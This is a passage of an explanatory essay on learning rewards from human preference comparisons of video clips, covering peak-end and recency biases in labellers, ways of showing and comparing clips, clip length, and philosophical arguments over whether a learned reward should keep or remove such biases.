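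### Credit for the whole segment

Taranovic and colleagues avoid dividing the credit when they train the policy. Their method, PAWS, still learns a number for every step, but uses only the total for each segment. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, and every action in a segment gets the same weight,

$$e^{A/\lambda},$$

where A is the segment's total and λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best segments. A smaller λ concentrates the training on fewer of them.

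Segment length still matters after the labels have been collected. When Taranovic and colleagues learned rewards from 64-step segments and then trained the policy on shorter segments, the average success rate fell from 78% at 64 steps to 76% at 32, 70% at 16 and 64% at 8. This fits their argument that the total reward over a segment is more reliable than the values of individual steps.

If a peak effect led a viewer to choose a clip for one brilliant second, PAWS makes the policy imitate the dull seconds around it just as strongly. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions, and they suggest learning different weights within each segment. The policy does stay close to recorded behaviour, though, so it has less opportunity to string together more high-value moments than any real clip contained. The learned total is still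 a sum of step values, so it can overrate a recorded clip with several peaks.

In the test with human labels, ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips per task. Each training run used only one person's labels, so no run mixed different people's habits of judgement. On the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer. On the button-pressing task, all three success rates were within two percentage points of one another.

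## Changing how clips are shown and compared

Researchers can't tell from choices between whole clips whether a viewer thought a kerb strike was very bad or just found it hard to ignore. They can change what viewers watch, which question viewers answer, or what viewers report besides their choice, instead of building a better model of the viewer.

### Videos that loop

Bewley and Lecue cite the peak-end rule as a reason viewers may not treat all moments of a video equally. Their survey therefore showed two videos side by side in an endless loop with no time limit, so that participants could review every part many times. The researchers hoped this would partly offset the peak-end effect, but they didn't measure whether it did, because every participant saw looping videos.

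The ratings came from sixty-two people, who judged ten pairs of runs for each of four simulated tasks. The learned rewards worked well for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed for reaching food in a maze and driving a car to a goal. Bewley and Lecue attribute the failures to the recordings. For instance, most runs that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so the learned reward covered the whole upper third. Yet agents learned all four tasks when a program with access to the true rewards labelled the same recordings. That program also labelled better-chosen pairs, so human judgement may or may not have caused the two failures.

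Looping doesn't necessarily change how much weight each moment gets. Suppose that memory fades exponentially with time constant τ, and that a viewer watches a clip of T seconds n times and answers at the end of the last pass. A moment s seconds before the end of the clip then has a total weight of

$$e^{-s/\tau}\,\big(1 + e^{-T/\tau} + \dots + e^{-(n-1)T/\tau}\big).$$

The bracket is the same for every moment, so the relative weights are the same as after one viewing.

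Looping a clip keeps recency from consistently favouring good endings if viewers stop at random points in the loop, because each moment is then equally likely to be the most recent one. Recency still adds noise to the answers. An interface could encourage random stopping points by starting each video at a random point, although the jump from the last frame back to the first might confuse people.

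Replay may also help viewers notice things they missed, but it gives them no reason to ignore a peak, since they see the kerb strike again on every pass. Researchers could measure the effect of replay by showing pairs of clips with the same rewards in a different order, looped for half of the viewers and played once for the others. A second pass adds a minute to a one-minute comparison. It adds only two seconds to a two-second comparison, but viewers have little to forget in one that short.

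Bewley and Lecue point out that the peak-end concern applies to videos and not to static displays such as line plots. A map of the delivery robot's route, with a mark at each kerb strike, would show the whole run at once. But it would omit the robot's speed and any near misses. Liersch and McKenzie also found that people's judgements of charts depend on how the charts are drawn.

### Teaching people a rule

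In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (version of April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people choose the way a preference model assumes they do. They used the delivery-van grid from the earlier work on regret and taught everyone what each event was worth. In each of three main experiments, they randomly assigned participants to a control group, a group steered toward partial return or a group steered toward regret.

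In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 in a control group saw no numbers. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. Showing them is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward.

The second experiment trained people, with ten in each group. Those in the partial-return group learned to work out a path's "score so far", practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on 12 of them. The regret group learned to add the best score still obtainable. The question in the real comparisons also named the score to use, so the training may not explain the whole effect.

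The third experiment changed only the question and had nine people per group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and the regret group chose the one that "reflects better decision-making".

The table shows how often the intended model, with no allowance for random error, predicted people's answers. People could also answer "same", so random guessing would not be expected to match their answers 50% of the time.

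| Change | Intended model | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

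The "new task" rows come from a follow-up, again with ten people per group. After training on the van, participants judged a spaceship in a world with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the regret group found it harder to focus (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the required score. The regret group also had less room to improve, since untrained people already followed regret fairly closely.

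In another follow-up, which added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, none of the changed questions significantly increased agreement with the model it was written for. One question did significantly shift answers toward the regret model, but the researchers had written it for a different model.

Training has drawbacks. Participants who skipped it finished in about half the time. People trained to add up rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while the regret group rated theirs at 6.3. A summing model still learned poor rewards from the answers of people trained to add up, partly because the data contained too few runs that ended early. The results also describe only the more attentive participants, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 of the 49 participants in the training experiment and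 33 of the 60 in the question experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues targeted partial return and regret, and did not measure peak-end or recency effects. Their clips lasted at most three moves, so participants had very little to remember. Training people to add up might reduce both effects in longer clips, because it makes them count every event. Asking for a total is probably not enough, since most of Vestergaard and Schultz's participants underweighted early coins despite being told to judge the total value. Those participants did not get the kind of practice with feedback that the van drivers had.

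### Questions that do the adding

Labelling instructions vary between studies. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, annotators choose the video that is "more helpful for achieving the goal". This wording probably encourages people to look beyond the end of the clip, which suits a regret model better than one that sums reward over the clip. An expert also labels five examples for each task and explains the reasoning. Annotators of Atari games play for at least ten minutes before they start labelling.

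The instructions in *S-EPOA* (2024), a preference-learning method, are more specific. For a simulated running cheetah, labellers should favour the clip with the higher sustained speed and, if the speeds are similar, the one in which the cheetah travels further. Distance is speed summed over time, so labellers who compare distances are comparing those sums without having to calculate them. The labellers were the researchers themselves, who probably had little need for the instructions.

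The same method could work for a delivery robot, with an on-screen counter showing the metres travelled and kerb strikes so far. The program can measure both without any estimate of what either is worth. Even a viewer who remembered only the last frame would have seen the totals for the whole clip. The viewer would still have to judge how much worse three strikes are than one, and the counter would cover only the events that somebody had thought to count.

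### How long a clip should be

Shorter clips give people less to forget, but they also give less context and cut off consequences. Suppose the delivery robot takes a kerb too fast about once every two minutes, at unpredictable times. The jolt loses the robot 10 points, and the ground it gains earns 8 points ten seconds later. The true value of the whole manoeuvre is −2, so the robot should slow down for kerbs.

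Suppose a labeller has half an hour to compare pairs of clips. The clips in each pair play once, side by side, and the labeller needs another three seconds to work out what is happening and answer. The labeller adds up what the clips show, but their memory fades with Hamberg and de Ridder's 26-second time constant. As in the earlier examples, the program fits a sum of step rewards by least squares. For the last column, the learned rewards are scaled so that the jolt itself stays at −10.

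| Clip length | Comparisons | Comparisons showing a jolt | Jolts cut off from their payoff | Learned value of the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 360 | 12 | 100% | −2.0 |
| 10 seconds | 138 | 21 | 100% | −2.0 |
| 30 seconds | 55 | 21 | 33% | −0.7 |
| 60 seconds | 29 | 18 | 17% | −0.5 |
| Whole two-minute runs | 15 | 13 | 0% | +1.8 |

Clips shorter than a whole run start at random moments. In whole runs, the payoff always follows the jolt and gets more weight, so the robot learns to take kerbs too fast. With clips of ten seconds or less, no clip shows both events, and random start times give each the same average weight. Two-second clips are wasteful, though, because the labeller spends more time getting oriented than watching, and only 12 of the 360 comparisons show a jolt.

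Ten-second clips therefore suit a labeller who judges only what is on the screen. The missing payoff does no harm, because other clips show it separately. But a labeller who looks ahead has to guess what the jolt will gain, and will approve of it if they guess 12 points instead of 8. With 30-second clips, this guess matters for only a third of the jolts. However, if the payoff were just one point higher, at 9 points, the learned value at 30 seconds would be about +0.5, and the robot would make the wrong choice.

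Peak weighting usually does more harm in longer clips, which is another reason to keep clips short. Clips can also be too short, since most of Mercer Moss's viewers wanted at least three seconds to judge picture quality.

Assmus and colleagues derive a bound that captures part of this trade-off. Suppose that a labeller watches N steps in total, in clips of L steps, and adds a guess about the future that is wrong by at most ν. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below

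$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where γ is the discount factor and step rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term grows with clip length, and the second shrinks because the guess concerns rewards further in the future, which count for less. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term about 3.2 times as large but reduces the second from 96% of ν to 61%. More viewing time lowers only the first term, which explains why the best clip length grew with viewing time in their simulations. The labeller in this model has a perfect memory, and adding a recency effect would usually favour shorter clips.

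Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 steps using simulated labellers that didn't forget anything, and found that longer clips somewhat improved the learned policy. They suspect that longer clips make it harder to tell which step led to the preference, but show more combinations of events.

### Where to cut, and what to pair

Cutting clips at random turns much of the recency effect into noise, as the jolt example illustrates. Choosing which clips to show at random also seems to do little harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the program picked clips uniformly at random because choosing them by the reward model's uncertainty had not improved results and had slowed training. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks worsened performance on some tasks. If a rule based on uncertainty or disagreement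 mostly picked clips that stopped just before a collision, it would also bring back the link between kinds of event and positions in the clip.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, suggests that labellers could choose the clip length themselves, or that the agent could adapt the length to how much detail it needs. This would save time on easy comparisons. But people would probably stop a clip when something striking happened, which would put peaks at the end, where a recency effect distorts judgements most.

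When both clips in a pair end in the same state, the viewer's guesses about the future cancel out, as they did in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations. Fading memory and peaks can still affect the choice. A robot that can stop anywhere will rarely end two clips in exactly the same state, so a looser match may have to do. For *STAIR* (2025), labellers watched pairs of two-second clips and judged whether both showed the same stage of a task. Two robots on the same stretch of pavement have roughly the same distance left to travel, which removes much of the difference in what viewers expect to happen next. However, if viewers only compare clips from the same stage, no comparison shows how one stage trades off against another.

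### Ratings, marks and reasons

If viewers rate a robot with a slider while they watch, the program gets a value for each moment. It can then add up these values itself, or use other viewers' overall verdicts to estimate how to weight them. However, slider ratings lag behind big changes, and in Pinson and Wolf's experiment the lag was longer than many clips. A viewer who sees a crash coming will also lower the slider before it happens, so the ratings may reflect what the viewer expects as well as the value of the current moment.

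A rater can mark the decisive moment with one click, but the mark shows only where value and weight together have the greatest effect. It can't separate the two or show the weight of the other moments.

Marks could still reveal a recency effect. Suppose many clips each contain two equally bad kerb strikes, one early and one late, and the order of the two strikes is swapped in half the clips. If labellers mark the late strike much more often, its position must matter. Labellers should choose between the clips before they mark anything, since looking for a decisive moment might make them judge by it.

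People can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road driving. For each, a person picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The researchers trained a network to predict the choice and the reasons together. They also tested a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

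They then trained policies on each learned reward combined with the task's own reward, at two strengths. Three annotators compared the policies' paths without knowing which version had produced them. The table shows how often the annotators preferred each version's path.

| What the reward model learned from | Weaker human reward | Stronger human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
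| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and the penalty | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a great deal, but the penalty did at least as well and required nothing more from the labeller. At the stronger setting, the policy trained with the penalty alone also reached its goal most often, in 82% of runs, compared with 73% with reasons added.

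Neither result shows which moments counted. "Safe clearance" could refer to one close pass or to the whole drive, and Nayak and colleagues' network predicts the reasons from a plain average over the clip, so it cannot link a reason to a moment. Their clip score also multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each later step, so a step 20 steps after the first counts only 12% as much, which is the opposite of a recency effect. The penalty on sudden changes should discourage the model from learning isolated spikes of reward, which might limit the harm from peak-weighted choices. But it would also spread the low reward for a real kerb strike over the harmless steps around it.

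The reasons people select could give more information about timing if the list included "one bad moment", "poor throughout" and "bad finish". Even then, people might not know why they chose as they did.

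## Whether a learned reward should keep or remove the bias

Suppose a program has learned how good each moment was for the people it serves, and also how their overall ratings depart from the sum of those moments. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent should aim for high ratings or a high sum. Early and colleagues raise this question in a footnote to *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way, since a program can't remove a bias it hasn't modelled.

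Their holiday planner, which learns from customers' star ratings, shows why it matters whether a learned reward keeps the bias. Suppose the planner divides a fixed budget over seven days, and the ratings follow the peak-end rule with equal weights on the peak and the end.

| Plan | Enjoyment each day, out of 10 | Total | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 49 | 7 |
| Key moments | 5, 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 9 | 44 | 9.5 |

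A planner that maximises ratings takes money from the ordinary days and spends it on a balloon flight and a farewell dinner. Its customers enjoy the week less but rate it higher. The planner could also drop the other five days, because a two-day holiday with only the flight and the dinner would still score 9.5.

### The case for adding up

Kahneman and colleagues (1997) describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he uses, so his choices can't show which one is better for him. To evaluate an episode without relying on memory, they start from a record of moment utility, where zero means neither good nor bad, and propose four conditions on how to judge the whole episode.

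| Condition | What it requires | Does the peak-end rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a stretch that is neither good nor bad changes nothing | No. A neutral minute after a painful ending improves the score |
| Better moments | Improving a moment never makes the whole worse | Yes |
| Better parts | Replacing one part with a better part improves the whole | No. Improving a dull morning does nothing if the peak and the end come later |
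| Equal additions | Adding the same utility for the same length of time to two episodes never changes their ranking | No. An extra point at the peak counts for more than one in a dull stretch |

Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given a technical continuity assumption, the first three conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where u(t) is moment utility at time t. The function v converts each level of moment utility into a value. It never falls as u rises, and v(0) = 0. The fourth condition, together with the first two, makes v a straight line, which leaves the plain sum.

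The neutral-time condition explains why position gets no weight. Adding nine neutral minutes before or after a good minute doesn't change the value of the episode, so the good minute must be worth the same at the end as at the start. The first two conditions also imply that extra pain can't improve an episode, so anyone who accepts them must call choosing the longer cold-water trial a mistake, even if they reject the rest of the theory.

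The condition about better parts is the most controversial, because it implies *separability*, meaning that the value of one part doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. A strenuous game of tennis is much less fun straight after a rich lunch, so separability seems plainly false. Kahneman and Riis reply in *Living, and thinking about it* that the lunch lowers the moment utility of the tennis itself, so the sum already takes the order into account. Similarly, winning $1,000 and then $1 million in a lottery is better than the reverse, because the smaller win brings little joy after the larger one. But if winning $100,000 after the million would bring as much joy as an unexpected $1,000 before it, Kahneman and Riis find it reasonable that $1,000 followed by $1 million has the same total utility as $1 million followed by $100,000.

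They defend *time neutrality*, the equal weighting of all moments, in a similar way. A graduation matters more than an ordinary day because people look forward to it, remember it and live differently afterwards. The sum already counts those earlier and later moments separately, so the ceremony itself needs no extra weight.

This is a good defence of equal weights, but it offers only limited support for the usual reward model. If lunch changes the value of tennis, the reward for tennis has to depend on what the person did earlier, so the theory permits non-Markovian rewards. It also relies on a separate measurement of moment utility, which reward learning lacks.

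### Reasons to care about the shape

People often plan sequences in ways that adding up the value of each separate event can't explain. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked Harvard students about a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant. Of those who preferred it to dinner at a local Greek restaurant, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. When the question included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57% put the French dinner second.

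In another question, 51 museum visitors chose between plans for five weekends. When they would eat at home on the other weekends, 88% preferred to have a French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. Loewenstein and Prelec then added a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend to both plans, and the share dropped to 49%. If people judged a plan by adding up the value of each weekend, the same lobster dinner in both plans should have made no difference.

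They explain these choices with a liking for improvement and a liking for spreading good things out:

$$\text{value} = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|.$$

Here $d_t$ is the utility that an even spread of the same total would have provided by time t, minus the utility received by then. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means the person likes an even spread.

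A liking for improvement is different from the peak-end rule. If the holiday planner moves the balloon flight from the fourth day to the first, the peak-end score stays at 9.5, but the sum of the $d_t$ falls from 12 to −3. A customer who values improvement therefore has a reason to object to the move.

Anticipation may explain some of the dinner choices. Someone looking forward to a French dinner may enjoy the weekends before it more, and that enjoyment belongs in the sum. The choices show that people don't add up the value of each dinner separately, but people might still accept a sum of how they felt at every moment.

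Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, makes a more fundamental objection. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. He expects most people to think the improving life better, even if the two contain the same moments of well-being in reverse order. If asked why, he thinks, they would be more likely to say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He therefore doubts the reply, which a defender of the sum could make, that people secretly imagine the pleasures and miseries of later life as more intense.

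Velleman doesn't think that happiness is worth more just because it comes late. He suspects that a politician who knew only that he would have ten successful years, in either his thirties or his fifties, wouldn't care which. He thinks it matters how the events are related. Winning an election after years of struggle makes the struggle worthwhile, but winning the lottery and retiring makes it unnecessary, even if the politician would be equally happy from then on either way. Velleman concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from the amounts and order of its good and bad moments.

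This counts against the peak-end rule as much as against the sum, since both are such formulas. If Velleman is right, the holiday planner should ask whether the week made sense as a whole, for instance whether a hard climb led to the view the customer had hoped for. His argument doesn't support making five days dull so that two can be good.

Trout gives one reply in *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*: people's intuitive standards for faring well give heavy weight to peaks and endings, including the final stretch of a life. If so, the preference for the improving life may come from the same habit of judgement that makes people choose extra pain. Kahneman and Riis give another. They imagine a woman of 60 about whom we know only that she was much happier in either her thirties or her forties, and they see no compelling reason why her life as a whole should be better if the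 happier decade came second. Their example is less vivid than Velleman's because it leaves out the events of her life, but Velleman would say that those events are what matter.

One compromise is to let the past affect how well someone is doing at a given moment, in which case a life's value might still be the sum of the value of its moments. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, considers why a life might be better if it improves over time, and Brown recounts and criticises his answer in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*. Dorsey's example is someone who wanders into a theatre and happens to receive the top award in American college football. The moment is surely worth less to that person than to a player who trained for years.

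Brown objects that a later event would then have to change how well the person was doing earlier. A player who alienated all their friends a year after the ceremony would turn out to have been worse off while holding the trophy, which Brown finds implausible. He also argues that the compromise undermines the original example. Once the moments include the value of the story, two lives with equal sums are equally good, which leaves no basis for the intuition that one was better. A reward function can avoid the first difficulty by rewarding a struggle's success when it happens, although the reward would then be a poor measure of how the person felt at that step.

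These arguments depend on narrative structure, and clips of behaviour, such as two seconds of steady walking, often have hardly any. Velleman allows that a life spent semiconscious and inactive from birth to death would be worth only the sum of its moments, because it has virtually no narrative structure.

### Memories as part of the experience

*Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) separates two roles of memory. People use memories to judge past experiences, often inaccurately, and they also enjoy or suffer from the memories themselves. Read had a painful colonoscopy as a student and still doubles up in fear when he recalls it. A gentler ending that added discomfort on the day could have been worth it if it had spared him some of that later fear.

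The same goes for the holiday planner. Its key-moments plan gives up 5 points of enjoyment during the week. If the balloon flight and the dinner brought more than 5 extra points of pleasure in later years, a sum over the whole period would favour that plan. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this, because they count a safari in Kenya, with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards, as one extended outcome. But a high star rating on the last day doesn't show how often the customer will think about the holiday, or with how much pleasure.

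Ratings also matter for practical reasons. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of vacations in which people's recalled enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, but their enjoyment during it did not. A travel company might therefore prefer to maximise ratings, but its customers may have no reason to want the same.

Kahneman once treated overall evaluations as flawed indicators of how people really felt, but he and Riis write that evaluations also matter in themselves, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives. They give no general rule for cases where experience and evaluation conflict. Frijters reports in *Happiness fast and slow* that by 2018 Kahneman held that the story of people's lives is what matters.

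### Experience, performance and success

Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases in which a "separate value judgment" makes experience the right criterion. But Read doubts that many cases qualify, because the measure of experience would have to capture everything the person felt, and the episode would have to leave the rest of the person's life unchanged. He also suggests that van Gogh might have preferred his life of struggle to a happier but unremarkable one. For clips, whether to remove the bias depends largely on what the viewer was asked to judge.

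When people rate *their own experience*, giving extra weight to the peak or the end is a mistake if the rating is meant to measure how the whole episode felt. Kahneman and Riis use the example of a music lover whose recording of a long symphony has a shocking scratch near the end. The listener says the scratch ruined the experience, but he had already enjoyed half an hour of music. If the memory of the scratch bothers him later, the total should include that annoyance, but only as much of it as he actually feels.

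The *quality of a performance* is different because people can value the order of its parts. Early and colleagues suggest training a gymnastics display on judges' scores. A routine that builds up to its hardest move may be better than the same moves in another order, and a clean landing may deserve special credit. If so, an agent that learned to save its best move for last would have learned part of what makes a routine good. But a judge who deducts more for a late wobble than for an identical early one, only because the late one is fresher in memory, has made an error. Asking judges to state their criteria beforehand would help distinguish such errors from real preferences about order.

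If the viewer judges *success at a task*, the ending is often evidence about the outcome. When a clip stops with the delivery robot at the customer's door, the viewer can reasonably give credit for end-state value. If the clip shows the delivery itself, the reward should already include what the delivery is worth, so extra weight on the last step would count it twice. A peak, such as a near miss with a pedestrian, can also be evidence. The near miss does no damage, but it suggests that the same policy will hit somebody on another day. Penalising near misses is a sensible substitute for penalising collisions when collisions are too rare to appear in the training data.

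A single rating can mix all three. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may give two stars because the ride was uncomfortable, the car drove badly or it arrived late. Asking separately about comfort, driving and arrival would give a program a better chance of treating the last minute correctly in each.

### One catastrophic moment

Suppose a delivery robot drives well for 49 steps of a 50-step clip and knocks down a child in the remaining step. A viewer scores each step from −10 to 10, giving 1 to each good step and −10 to the collision. The total is 39 and the average is 0.78. A cautious robot that gets 0.5 at every step has a total of 25 and an average of 0.5, so the robot that hit the child scores higher on both measures.

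The viewer who rejects that clip outright seems to be right. The peak-end rule seems to do better than the sum because the scale has no score low enough for the collision. The function v in the first theorem can be as steep as necessary. If it gives the collision a value of −10,000, the clip's total is −9,951, with every step still weighted equally.

A very high penalty also represents the harm better than a very high weight does, because hitting a second child then adds another 10,000. Removing a supposed bias is especially dangerous here. Choices between whole clips are often consistent with either a high penalty or a high weight, so a program that misclassified the viewer's horror as a peak effect could wrongly reduce the penalty from 10,000 to 10.

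Even with a penalty of 10,000, an agent that maximises its average return will accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a child whenever this gains it more than 5 points. Velleman thinks that some misfortunes in a life can't be offset by any amount of well-being elsewhere in it, and many people would say that no number of faster deliveries can offset a child's injury. No finite penalty rules out every such trade, so a designer who agrees with them needs a separate limit on the risk of collision that applies regardless of the total reward.

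### What a designer has to decide

A designer has to say what the sum is supposed to measure before calling a departure from it an error. Harms such as damaged parcels and trampled flower beds add up, so a viewer who overlooks half of them has misjudged the total. A gymnastics routine may have no such total, in which case a judgement that departs from the sum isn't a mistake about it.

The designer also has to choose the period over which to judge behaviour. The best plan for a week's holiday can change if the next ten years of memories also count. Similarly, a robot's jolt that looks bad in a ten-second clip may save a delivery a minute later.

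Another question is whose judgement should settle a disagreement. Early and colleagues connect their question to the difference between what people want and what they want to want. The holiday planner could look for this difference by showing customers both plans day by day before they book. People who see two painful episodes side by side almost always avoid the one with extra pain, so this kind of display can correct some mistakes. A customer who sees the five duller days and still chooses the balloon flight and the dinner may simply want that holiday.

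Overriding such a choice would need a further argument. Kahneman and colleagues reject the assumption that people generally know what is good for them, but they say they are not supporting paternalism. They think the value of freedom and the high risk that people with the power to coerce will abuse that power are better reasons to leave people's decisions alone.
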